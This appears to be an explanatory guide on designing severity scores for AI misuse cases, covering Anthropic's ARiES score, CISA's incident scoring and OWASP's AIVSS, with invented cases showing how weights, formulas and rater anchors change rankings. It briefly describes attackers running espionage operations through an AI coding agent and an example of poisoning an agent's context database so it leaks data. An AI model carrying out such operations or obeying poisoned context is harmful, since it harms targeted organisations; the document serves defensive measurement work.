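# Building AI misuse severity scores whose rankings and trends hold when the weights change

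## What a misuse severity score is, and the example used throughout

A misuse severity score is a number for how serious a case of AI misuse is. People use AI systems to write malware, run scams, watch dissidents and produce propaganda, and the companies that run these systems ban accounts for it, sometimes many hundreds in a year. Someone then has to decide which cases matter most. To produce a severity score, raters judge a few aspects of each case separately, and a fixed formula combines their judgements into one figure, usually between 0 and 100.

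The formula's weights set how much each aspect counts toward the total. People choose them by judgement, since no measurement shows that an attacker's skill and intent should count for 35 percent of the total rather than 30. A reader who sees only the final score therefore cannot tell whether a ranking of cases, a label such as "high risk", or a reported rise in severity from one half-year to the next reflects the cases themselves or the choice of weights.

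A misuse case is one actor, account or operation that used an AI system to cause or attempt harm, and that raters score as a unit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage actor, GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, using AI to rebuild malware whenever security products detected it, register domains for phishing, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Treating all of that as one case seems natural. GTG-50014 is harder to count. It covers several clusters of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. The clusters had their own tools and working methods, but Anthropic's investigators judged them to be parts of one operation. Raters could score them together as one case with a very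 large impact, or operator by operator as several cases with smaller impacts. Either choice is defensible, but the average score and the number of severe cases will differ, so a builder has to settle the unit before rating anything and then keep to it.

### Who scores cases, and for what

AI developers are in the best position to score misuse of their own systems because they hold the prompts and the records of what the model did. Outside researchers mostly work from what the developers publish. Severity scoring is older than AI misuse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scores the cyber incidents that federal agencies report to it, whether or not AI was involved. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list eight components of the score, including functional impact, recoverability and the character of the actor. The reporting agency supplies some of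 the information, and CISA's analysts assess the actor, how much other sectors depend on the affected system, and the potential impact.

According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, the American system multiplies each component's score by its weight and adds the results, which gives a total between 0 and 100. The total determines a priority level, and each level has its own colour. The "emergency" level, in black, is for incidents that pose an imminent, wide-scale threat to critical infrastructure.

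Anyone can try the formula in the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a web tool from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. US-CERT says the demo uses the same method it uses internally, but with notional values that differ from the government's own configuration. It recommends that other organisations change the values to suit their needs. Two organisations can therefore apply the same published method correctly and give the same incident different scores, so a score means little without the weights that produced it.

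People use severity scores for four main purposes, and each depends on the weights in its own way.

Ordering investigations is the least demanding use of a severity score. A team with time for ten cases this week needs the ten most serious ones. The order within those ten hardly matters, and the order among the remaining cases matters even less. Changing the weights does harm only if it changes which cases the team investigates.

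Ranking is a stronger claim. Publishing that one operation was worse than another, or the worst so far, compares particular pairs of cases, and the order of any pair might change under different weights. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gap between two cases doesn't matter, except that a small gap is easier to reverse.

A tier is a named band of scores, such as low, medium, high or critical, and its cut-off is the score at which it begins. A case's tier depends on its score, so it can change even when the ranking doesn't. For example, if a tier begins at 55 and new weights lower every score by two points, a case that falls from 56 to 54 drops a tier although the ranking is the same. This matters most when many cases score close to a cut-off, or when a tier triggers an action such as a referral to the police.

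Reporting a trend means comparing two sets of cases, usually by their average score or by the share that reaches a given tier. The weights can determine whether severity appears to rise or fall. Suppose that raters use a scale of 0 to 10, and that from one year to the next the average rating for the model's contribution rises by one point, the average rating for the actor's skill and intent falls by one, and the other averages stay the same. If the two aspects have equal weights, average severity does not change. If the weights are 0.40 for the model's contribution and 0.30 for the actor's skill and intent, it rises by one point out of 100, and if those weights are swapped, it falls by one point.

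### ARiES, the main real example

In June 2026 Anthropic published the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which scores each case of AI-enabled cyber misuse from 0 to 100. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applies it to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and the company's threat intelligence team found the accounts. For each one, the team wrote a summary of the observed activity, extracted the attack techniques from it, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

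The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned that year. The team chose them because it knew enough about them to map their techniques. Averages over them, such as the mean score of 46.8, therefore describe well-documented cases and may not hold for misuse in general. Anthropic's shorter companion piece, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), calls the accounts "cases", and both texts use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. Neither explains how the team treated a person who held several accounts.

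ARiES has three components, which are aspects of a case that each receive their own rating. The names in brackets below are those used for the same three ideas in the invented example further down.

| ARiES component | Points | What it covers | Who or what rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (actor threat) | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, attempts to evade detection | Claude grades technical sophistication from the actor's prompts and tool use; no rater named for intent or evasion |
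| Vulnerability (model contribution) | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the risk of the interface | No rater named |
| Impact (impact) | 0–30 | Actual or potential real-world consequences | Anthropic's safety classifiers, together with its investigators |

In ARiES, "vulnerability" covers how far the AI model can help with the harm in question, and whether the actor reached it through a chat window or through something that can automate actions. This differs from the usual security meaning, a weakness in the target such as an unpatched server. Programmatic access and agentic coding tools, which let the model run commands as well as suggest them, earn the most points. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic tries to judge a somewhat different idea, "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor did with AI than the same actor would have done without it,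 in terms of speed, scale and depth. Both ideas are about what the AI contributed, but a powerful interface used by someone who barely needed it would score high on the ARiES component and low on uplift.

Claude, a language model, rates technical sophistication by the expertise the task required, the operator's skill, how far the tools were purpose-built rather than off the shelf, and the depth of capability shown. The impact rating combines automatic and human judgement. It covers potential as well as actual consequences, so an account can score points for impact before anyone has found a victim.

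Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, but Guru and colleagues add the three components so that a zero on one does not make the whole score zero. The total determines whether an account's tier is low, medium, high or critical. The text of the report doesn't give the cut-offs for these tiers or show how the points within a component are divided, for example how many of the 35 threat points go to intent and how many to sophistication. An outsider therefore cannot recompute an account's score or check its tier from the text alone.

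Anthropic has used ARiES in all the ways described above. One case ranks highest, with the maximum score of 100: an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and labels GTG-1002. Since the three component maximums add up to 100, this operation must have received the maximum on every component. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts in the medium tier, and some low-risk accounts used more, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. Guru and colleagues judged that it stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the agent carry out long stretches of the attack by itself.

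The scores are also used to compare groups. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network they have already broken into, averaged 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall mean. Trends are reported by tier, and the share of accounts at medium or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The published check on the weights covers only one ingredient, technical sophistication, and removing it barely changed the ranking.

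The scores also affect detection, because Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high ARiES scores. The weights chosen for one year's analysis can therefore influence which accounts the company finds the next year. They may also influence how it scores those accounts, since classifiers of this kind supply part of the impact rating.

### The formula and six invented cases

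Because the ARiES ratings for individual accounts do not appear in the report, a small example with visible numbers is more useful for seeing what weights do. None of the six cases below is real. Each has three ratings from 0 to 10: actor threat (*a*), for the intent and ability of the people involved; model contribution (*m*), for how much the AI system added; and impact (*i*), for the harm done or likely. The severity score is

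*S* = 10 × (*w*ₐ × *a* + *w*ₘ × *m* + *w*ᵢ × *i*)

where *w*ₐ, *w*ₘ and *w*ᵢ are the weights of the three components. None of them is negative, and together they add up to 1. Multiplying by 10 turns a result between 0 and 10 into one between 0 and 100. A score of this form, a weighted sum of components, is an additive score.

The baseline weights are 0.35 for actor threat, 0.35 for model contribution and 0.30 for impact, as in ARiES. ARiES expresses them as point limits, but capping a component at 35 points out of 100 is the same as giving it a weight of 0.35. These are nominal weights, the ones written in the formula. One extra point on *a* or *m* raises the severity score by 3.5, and one extra point on *i* raises it by 3.

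| Case | *a* | *m* | *i* | Points from *a* | Points from *m* | Points from *i* | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 31.5 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 28.0 | 10.5 | 21.0 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 44.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 24.0 |

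The ratings suggest different kinds of misuse. Case 1 might involve a capable group that ran a damaging operation largely through an AI agent. In case 2, skilled attackers did serious harm and could have done most of it without the model. Case 3 looks more like a beginner who had the model do nearly all the work, with moderate results so far. Case 4 has middling ratings on everything. Case 5 looks like a fairly able actor who has achieved little, and case 6 like someone who hardly got started. The baseline order, from most to least severe, is 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6.

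Cases 3 and 4 are only 2.5 points apart. Case 4 leads by two rating points on actor threat and by two on impact, and case 3 leads by three on model contribution. The gap between their scores is therefore

*S*(case 4) − *S*(case 3) = 10 × (2*w*ₐ − 3*w*ₘ + 2*w*ᵢ)

The weights add up to 1, so *w*ₐ + *w*ᵢ = 1 − *w*ₘ and the gap simplifies to 10 × (2 − 5*w*ₘ). The gap depends only on the weight on model contribution, not on how the rest is split between actor threat and impact. Case 4 leads by 2.5 points at *w*ₘ = 0.35, the two cases tie at 0.40, and case 3 leads by 2.5 points at 0.45.

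A developer that cares mainly about what its own model made possible could well choose 0.45. A police force that cares mainly about dangerous people and their victims might choose 0.25. Guru and colleagues give reasons for adding the components but none for dividing the points 35, 35 and 30. If several weightings are equally reasonable, and the order of cases 3 and 4 depends on which one the builder picks, should a severity score rank one above the other?

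## Decide what the score means and whether its parts may be added

The question about cases 3 and 4 depends on the assumption that a weighted sum is a sensible way to combine the three ratings. Sometimes it isn't, and a builder can check this before choosing any weights by comparing cases and asking which is worse. The builder first has to write down what "worse" means. It could mean that the case did more harm or that the developer's model is more to blame, and these two meanings can put the same cases in different orders. Guru and colleagues designed ARiES to identify the actors and techniques that most deserve defenders' attention. The builder can apply that meaning to the six invented cases, so that a higher score means a case deserves more of an investigating team's time.

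### What a weighted sum assumes

The weights in a sum are exchange rates between components. At the baseline weights of 0.35 for model contribution and 0.30 for impact, six rating points of model contribution add 21 points of severity, and so do seven rating points of impact. A case can therefore lose six points on model contribution and gain seven on impact with no change in its score, and anyone who uses these weights accepts that trade. This property is called compensation, because a high value on one component makes up for a low value on another.

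The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual on indices that compare countries, treats weights of this kind as trade-offs, not measures of importance. A weight of 0.30 on impact means that one point of impact adds slightly less to the score than one point on either of the other two components. It doesn't mean that impact matters less, because the trade-off depends on how much harm the raters count as one point.

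The trade-off between two components also has to stay the same whatever the level of the third. *Modelling Preferences* (Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, 2015) describes this condition in a form that is easy to test. A scorer compares two cases that have the same rating on one component and decides which is worse, then changes that rating to another shared value and decides again. If the answer ever changes, no weighted sum can reproduce the scorer's judgments.

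Suppose one case has actor threat 8 and impact 3, another has actor threat 4 and impact 7, and both have the same rating for model contribution. The baseline sum puts the case with the stronger actor 2 points ahead at every level of model contribution, since 4 × 3.5 − 4 × 3 = 2. If the model hardly contributed (*m* = 1), an investigator might look first at the case that did more damage. If the model did most of the work (*m* = 9), they might worry more about the skilled actor, who has learned to run attacks through an AI system and will probably do it again. Both judgements are reasonable, but no weighted sum can produce both, because any given set of weights puts the cases in the same order at *m* = 1 as at *m* = 9. Stretching or squeezing the rating scales doesn't help either.

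Decision theorists call the condition preferential independence. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more components, an additive score that matches someone's ranking exists exactly when the trade-offs within every group of components are independent of the components outside it. The standard references are a 1960 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu and a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Bouyssou and colleagues note that the full conditions are much more complicated when each scale has only a limited number of levels, as ratings from 0 to 10 do. For a severity score built from such ratings, failing the test therefore rules out a sum, but passing it does not quite guarantee that a sum will match the ranking.

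The condition is hard to meet. In the OECD handbook's example of a failure, laboratory experiments found that sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. AI misuse could easily involve similar interactions. A model that writes working malware probably adds more danger when used by a group that already has access to a network than by someone with nowhere to run it.

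Passing the test shows that the components can be added on *some* scale, but not that the raters used that scale. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life by multiplying its quality (from 0.2 to 1), the square root of its length in years, and a term for how much the person can consume. These preferences pass the test. Asked which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6, but the right answer for an additive score is about 0.45. To find it, the person would have to work out which quality splits the range into two improvements that are each worth giving up the same number of years of life, here 40 out of 50. Hardly anyone does this in practice, and an analyst who adds up the natural answers gets a formula that can rank lives in the wrong order.

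People who rate misuse also judge actor threat from 0 to 10 on its own, without asking how much impact they would trade for an extra point. Their raw ratings can be added only if a further condition holds, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. Moving from one level to another on a component must add the same severity whatever the levels of the other components. A builder can check this by asking whether a rise in model contribution from 2 to 6 is as serious when the user is a curious teenager as when the user is a state espionage team, and many people would say it isn't.

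A plain weighted sum of ratings also assumes that every step along a component is worth the same. In an example from Bouyssou and colleagues, a student choosing a sports car would pay as much to gain 0.2 seconds of acceleration at the fast end of the range as to gain a full second at the slow end. An additive score can handle this only if the builder rescales the component before adding.

Unlike a ranking, an average or a statement that severity rose by five points is meaningful only if the gaps between scores are meaningful. A builder who wants to report either one also needs difference independence.

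### Two cases that strain the sum

Two more invented cases show where adding the ratings gives questionable results. Case A has the ratings (9, 0, 10), in the order actor threat, model contribution, impact. A very capable group did enormous damage, and the model contributed nothing, perhaps because it refused every request. The baseline sum gives case A 61.5, higher than case 2, where the model gave some help with a damaging attack. That ranking makes sense if the score measures how dangerous the group is, but it is hard to defend if the score measures AI misuse.

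Case B has the ratings (8, 8, 0). A capable actor built something dangerous with a lot of help from the model, and no harm has occurred so far. The sum is 56, half a point below case 4, where there was real harm. Multiplying the components gives cases A and B a score of zero.

Guru and colleagues chose to add the parts of the score because multiplying them would give zero in some concerning cases, and they describe two. In one, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent experiments with an agentic coding tool and accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread from machine to machine. A product would be zero, although the model has helped to make something dangerous. In the other, an actor with plain malicious intent gets the model to produce working malware, but nobody has identified a victim yet. A product would again be zero, when the developer most wants its detection systems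 to flag the account. Addition gives both accounts a score above zero. Guru and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that ARiES scores express how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

This is a good argument when the score is used to decide which accounts to look at, since a team that waits for a victim will often be late. But it depends heavily on the zeros, and ARiES should produce few of them. Working malware can earn impact points before anyone uses it, and intent is only one of four ingredients of the threat component. Multiplying the three component totals would push both accounts down the list without necessarily reducing their scores to zero. Case B's zero comes from counting only harm that has already happened. The impact rating for the six cases also covers likely harm, so few raters would give case B a zero.

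Guru and colleagues also want a score that stays meaningful when a dimension is "absent or unclear", but absent and unclear dimensions are separate problems. A rating of 0 is correct when investigators know that the model contributed nothing, but wrong when they don't know what the actor intended. That mistake lowers the score in a sum too, though by less than in a product.

### Products, geometric means and gates

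The traditional product of threat, vulnerability and impact looks like a rival to the sum, but a product is itself a sum, of logarithms:

log(*a* × *m* × *i*) = log *a* + log *m* + log *i*

Sorting cases by the product gives the same order as sorting them by the sum of the logarithms. The version with weights is the weighted geometric mean,

*G* = 10 × *a*^*w*ₐ × *m*^*w*ₘ × *i*^*w*ᵢ

and its logarithm is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the ratings. At the baseline weights the two formulas compare as follows.

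| Case | Ratings (*a*, *m*, *i*) | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 9 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 8, 3, 7 | 59.5 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 6 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| 5 | 6, 5, 2 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 1 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| A | 9, 0, 10 | 61.5 | 0 |
| B | 8, 8, 0 | 56.0 | 0 |

Case 4 overtakes case 2 although the weights are the same, because the geometric mean favours cases with even ratings and case 2 has a 3 for model contribution. The OECD handbook gives a starker example with four equally weighted indicators. A country with the values 21, 1, 1 and 1 and a country with 6 on everything have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's 1s to 2 lifts its geometric mean by 19 percent, while raising one of the second country's 6s to 7 lifts its geometric mean by only 4 percent. A rater's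 mistake on a misuse case's lowest rating therefore distorts its geometric mean the most. Raising case 6's impact from 1 to 2 adds 3 points to its sum and 4.8 to its geometric mean.

The disagreement between adding and multiplying is partly about scale. In a sum, raising a rating from 1 to 2 adds as much to the score as raising it from 5 to 6. In a product, raising it from 1 to 2 doubles the score, as does raising it from 5 to 10. Which method is appropriate depends on what the ratings stand for. If raters add one point of impact for each tenfold increase in losses, and the other scales work the same way, adding the ratings amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities.

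The rest of the disagreement is about zeros. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no rescaling can turn a product containing a zero into an ordinary sum. Builders sometimes replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. With 1, cases A and B get geometric means of 43.1 and 42.9, just above case 5. With 0.1, they get 19.2 and 21.5, and case A drops below case 6, in which the actor hardly got started.

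A gate is a condition that a case must meet before it gets any score, for instance that model contribution is at least 1. It is a more explicit way to handle zeros. This gate removes case A, which is a serious crime but not AI misuse, and leaves case B at 56. It applies to model contribution and not to completed harm because AI misuse requires some contribution from the model but can occur without completed harm. The drawback is that a one-point difference in model contribution can decide whether a case is excluded or ranked near the top. A case rated (9, 1, 10) scores 65, which places it second on the list, but the same case with a 0 for model contribution is left out.

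Minimum levels apply to tiers instead. A builder could rule that no case enters the critical tier with an impact below 5, however high its total, or that any case with an impact of 10 counts as at least high. Rules like these limit compensation only where people object to it, and the sum still determines the tier in all other cases.

The OECD handbook also describes methods that allow no compensation between components. One family compares cases two at a time and places a case above another if the components on which it does better carry more than half of the total weight. With three components, each carrying less than half the weight, a case has to do better on two of them. For the six cases, this gives the baseline order, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, under every such set of weights, which is useful when people disagree about weights. However, the method ignores the size of differences, so a case rated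 (6, 6, 0) ranks above one rated (5, 5, 10). It can also produce cycles, as when (9, 5, 1) beats (5, 1, 9), which beats (1, 9, 5), which beats (9, 5, 1). Finally, it produces no score that could be averaged or cut into tiers.

A weighted sum with a gate on model contribution is a defensible way to order an investigating team's work on the six invented cases. All six pass the gate, so their scores don't change.

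### How AIVSS mixes adding and multiplying

Builders can also combine the two operations in one formula. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It scores weaknesses in AI agents (systems that pursue goals and act through external tools), not cases of misuse. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

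The calculation starts from the flaw's score under CVSS, the software industry's standard rating of technical severity from 0 to 10. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. These ratings determine how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the formula fills in:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × exploit multiplier] × mitigation factor

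The exploit multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a company's public relations agent uses for context, and the agent leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the ten ratings add up to 7.5. The agent's features add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1 points, so the final score is 8.9, which moves the flaw from the medium band to the top of the high band.

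In AIVSS, the number of points an agent feature adds depends on the severity of the flaw. A full rating on one feature adds 0.41 points when the CVSS score is 5.8 and only 0.06 when it is 9.4. Difference independence fails by design, because OWASP's theory is that an agent's abilities amplify technical flaws. Before mitigation, a high value for either the flaw or the agent's features is enough to push the score up, whereas in a product a low value for either part would pull it down. OWASP gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 that ends up at 7.1, and advises restricting the agent in such a case because patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much.

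The mitigation factor is a multiplier, so its range can move a score from one severity band to another. OWASP's example of an agent that attackers trick into misusing its tools scores 9.9 with weak safeguards. With strong safeguards, the factor would be 0.67 and the score 6.6, in the medium band. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional figure that the designers reached through discussion and that still needs to be calibrated against real deployments.

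OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. It also tells them to treat scores within the same severity band as equal when setting priorities. Anthropic does average ARiES scores. Guru and colleagues don't argue that equal gaps in ARiES represent equal differences in concern, so OWASP's caution seems to apply to the mean ARiES score of 46.8 as well.

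### Components that don't move together

The components of a severity score often correlate only weakly with one another. In some kinds of measurement, this suggests that something is wrong with one of the components. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, gives the example of trust, which researchers might measure with three questions about confidence. If a person's trust causes all three answers, the answers should agree, and an item that disagrees with the rest is suspect. Methodologists call such a measure reflective.

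In a formative measure, the parts cause or make up the thing being measured. They don't have to correlate, and Kruasom rejects internal consistency as a criterion for them. Misuse severity is formative because no underlying severity causes both the attacker's skill and the model's helpfulness. A skilled attacker may need the model less. Dropping a component because it doesn't correlate with the others would change what the score measures.

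In ARiES, technical sophistication correlates with the remaining risk components at only 0.28. If ARiES were a reflective measure, this would be a reason to remove sophistication. On the formative view, the low correlation means that sophistication carries information the other components lack. Whether to keep it then depends on whether defenders should care about an actor's skill, which statistics can't determine.

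Kruasom also separates formative measures in the strict sense, in which listed causes plus some unlisted ones produce a distinct thing, from composites, which are just weighted combinations. The severity score is a composite, so changing its weights changes its meaning. A score that gives model contribution a weight of 0.45 therefore measures a different quantity from one that gives it 0.35, and it isn't surprising that the two differ on cases 3 and 4.

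According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most methodologists who write about formative measurement, including Edwards, now reject it, while Bollen and Diamantopoulos are among the few who defend it. The objection, as Kruasom describes it, is that formative models confuse a thing with its causes. The builder of a misuse score can avoid most of this objection by calling the score an index, constructed by a stated rule for a stated purpose, and not claiming that it measures severity the way a thermometer measures temperature. The builder then can't defend the weights as the true ones.

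### Checking the score against something outside it

An index should still be checked against data that didn't go into it. The OECD handbook suggests correlating an index with a related, independently measured quantity. It compares a Technology Achievement Index with national income per head and finds that, among OECD countries, the two share 47 percent of their variance. For misuse, a builder could compare the score with losses that victims later confirm, or with how experienced investigators rank the case summaries without seeing any ratings. The comparison has to fit the meaning of the score. If the score stands for attention deserved, case B should rank high even with no losses, and a modest correlation with losses would not count against the score.

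The handbook also recommends recomputing the correlation under many random weightings (it suggests 10,000) and reporting the lowest, median and highest values, which shows whether the agreement depends on a lucky choice of weights. It advises removing any variable that appears in both measures before correlating them. Many indices of sustainable development include national income, for example, so they correlate with national income partly because they contain it.

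One of the most striking ARiES findings may partly result from how the score is built. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, because the accounts that used AI for it scored nearly ten points above the average. They also write that activities such as lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that refers to points that the scoring method assigns, some of the gap is there by construction. Adding ten points for lateral movement would by itself produce a gap of about this size between otherwise identical groups. But the phrase could also be a loose way of saying that accounts with these activities ended up with high scores, and they don't publish the weights that would settle it.

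Guru and colleagues handled this problem for technical sophistication, which they removed from the score "to avoid circularity" before computing the correlation of 0.28. The same step would work for lateral movement if someone rescored all 832 accounts without any points that depend on it and compared the groups again. Until then, the finding is weak evidence that lateral movement marks dangerous actors, however plausible the idea is on other grounds.

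The finding about interfaces is more convincing because the scoring rule would tend to produce the opposite result. Accounts restricted to the chat window, to programmatic access or to agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though the rule gives more points for the last two. The extra points were evidently too small to show, or accounts with agentic tools earned fewer points elsewhere.

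### An index or an estimate of expected loss

To estimate how much more damage cybercriminals will do next year because of AI, a developer can use a multiplicative model but not an index of concern. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, each for one type of attack, such as ransomware. Each model multiplies four factors to give expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

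If 50 attackers each try four times a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, they produce ten successes and $2 million of damage a year. The units fix how these factors combine, so nobody has to choose weights. Zeros also make sense, since with no attackers there is no damage. If AI doubles either the probability of success or the number of attackers, expected damage doubles.

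The factors are hard to estimate. For one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The experts judged how each factor would change with an AI system's results on two benchmarks of hacking ability. For the other models, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts. The researchers turned each estimate into a range of possible values and combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for every factor and recording the resulting damage.

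In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the level without AI. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The language models often predicted a smaller effect than the experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They publish the figures so that experts can see which factor they disagree about and improve it.

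Unlike an estimate in dollars per year, an index of concern cannot later be checked against recorded losses, which is a real weakness. But the four factors describe a population of future attacks, and an investigator reviewing a single banned account has no use for the expected number of attackers. Economic damage also leaves out much of what makes misuse serious. For example, an operation that uses a model to track dissidents may cause its victims almost no financial loss.

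## Rate the components so that different raters agree

An additive score is calculated from ratings that people choose after reading a case summary. If a second rater gives case 3 an impact of 5 instead of 4, its score rises from 54 to 57 and it overtakes case 4. Changing the weights would reverse the two cases only if the weight on model contribution went above 0.40. One rating point can therefore matter more than most disagreements about weights, so a builder should find out how much raters differ before debating them.

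### Write anchors that raters can check

The rubric, the written guide that raters follow, should limit each component to one aspect of the case and give each level an anchor, a description of what earns that level. Each anchor should name something raters can look up in the record. For example, "a company could not work for two days" leaves much less to a rater's judgment than "serious harm" does.

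Users of CVSS, the software industry's severity rating, barely agreed in one study on its Scope metric, which records whether an attack reaches resources beyond the security authority of the flawed software. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users rate four vulnerabilities each. For every vulnerability on which they studied Scope, about 60 percent of raters chose one value and 40 percent the other. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete.

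Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often participants' ratings matched the official guidance. Consulting the documentation while rating helped, but only about a quarter of participants normally used it, and 30 percent had never read it. The guidance on difficult cases was also spread over several documents. A builder can avoid that problem by putting the anchors and the rulings on difficult cases on the form where the rater enters the number.

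The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a five-level scale of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with quantifiable criteria. The table below defines a similar scale for impact in the invented example, with invented thresholds.

| Impact | Money lost | Systems and data | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, after a search | None affected, after a search | None affected, after a search |
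| 1–2 | Under $10,000 | One device, or records of under 100 people | One person harassed |
| 3–4 | $10,000 to $100,000 | One organisation's files, or records of 100 to 10,000 people | Several people harassed |
| 5–6 | $100,000 to $1 million | One organisation unable to work for a day, or records of 10,000 to 1 million people | Someone forced to move home |
| 7–8 | $1 million to $10 million | Several organisations unable to work for a day, or records of over 1 million people | Someone detained or badly injured |
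| 9–10 | Over $10 million | A hospital, power or water service interrupted | Someone killed |
| U | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The rater finds the most severe row that any column reaches. The case gets the lower of that row's two numbers if only one column reaches it, or the higher if two or three do. A fraud that costs a firm $300,000 scores 5, or 6 if it also stops the firm from working for two days. These numbers only put the levels in order, and whether the steps between them are equal is a question for rescaling.

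### Count each fact once

Double counting occurs when one fact raises two components. Suppose a rater learns that an actor ran the model through an agentic tool. The rater adds two points to actor threat because the set-up looks professional, and two to model contribution because the agent did more of the work. The severity score rises by 14 points, although nobody decided that using an agentic tool should add that much.

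ARiES can count the same advantage twice, because it can give points for an actor's tools under threat and for the interface under vulnerability. An actor who builds custom software around Claude Code could get points under both. This probably has little effect on Anthropic's ranking, because Guru and colleagues report that 80 percent of the actors misused Claude Code, so most of them would have received the same extra points.

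To avoid counting a fact twice, a rubric can include a list that assigns each kind of fact to one component. In the running example, software that the actor wrote counts toward actor threat, steps that the model carried out count toward model contribution, and what happened to victims counts toward impact. To test the list, a rater can remove one fact from a case summary and rate the case again. If two ratings fall, the rubric counts that fact twice. Components may still rise together for good reasons, such as when skilled actors do more damage, as they often do, because the damage is a separate fact with its own evidence.

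### Keep observed and potential impact apart

Because the ARiES impact rating covers both actual and potential consequences, an outsider can't tell whether an account scored points because a company lost money or because an investigator thought it might. Databases of AI incidents usually separate the two. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), explains that the OECD's monitor calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could have. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when they checked. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

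A builder can do the same by having raters enter two impact ratings, one for observed harm and one for potential harm, and using the higher one in the formula. Case B from the previous section, the capable actor who built something dangerous with the model's help, has an observed impact of 0. If its potential impact is 6, its score rises from 56 to 74. Readers who care only about harm done can still calculate the lower score from the observed rating.

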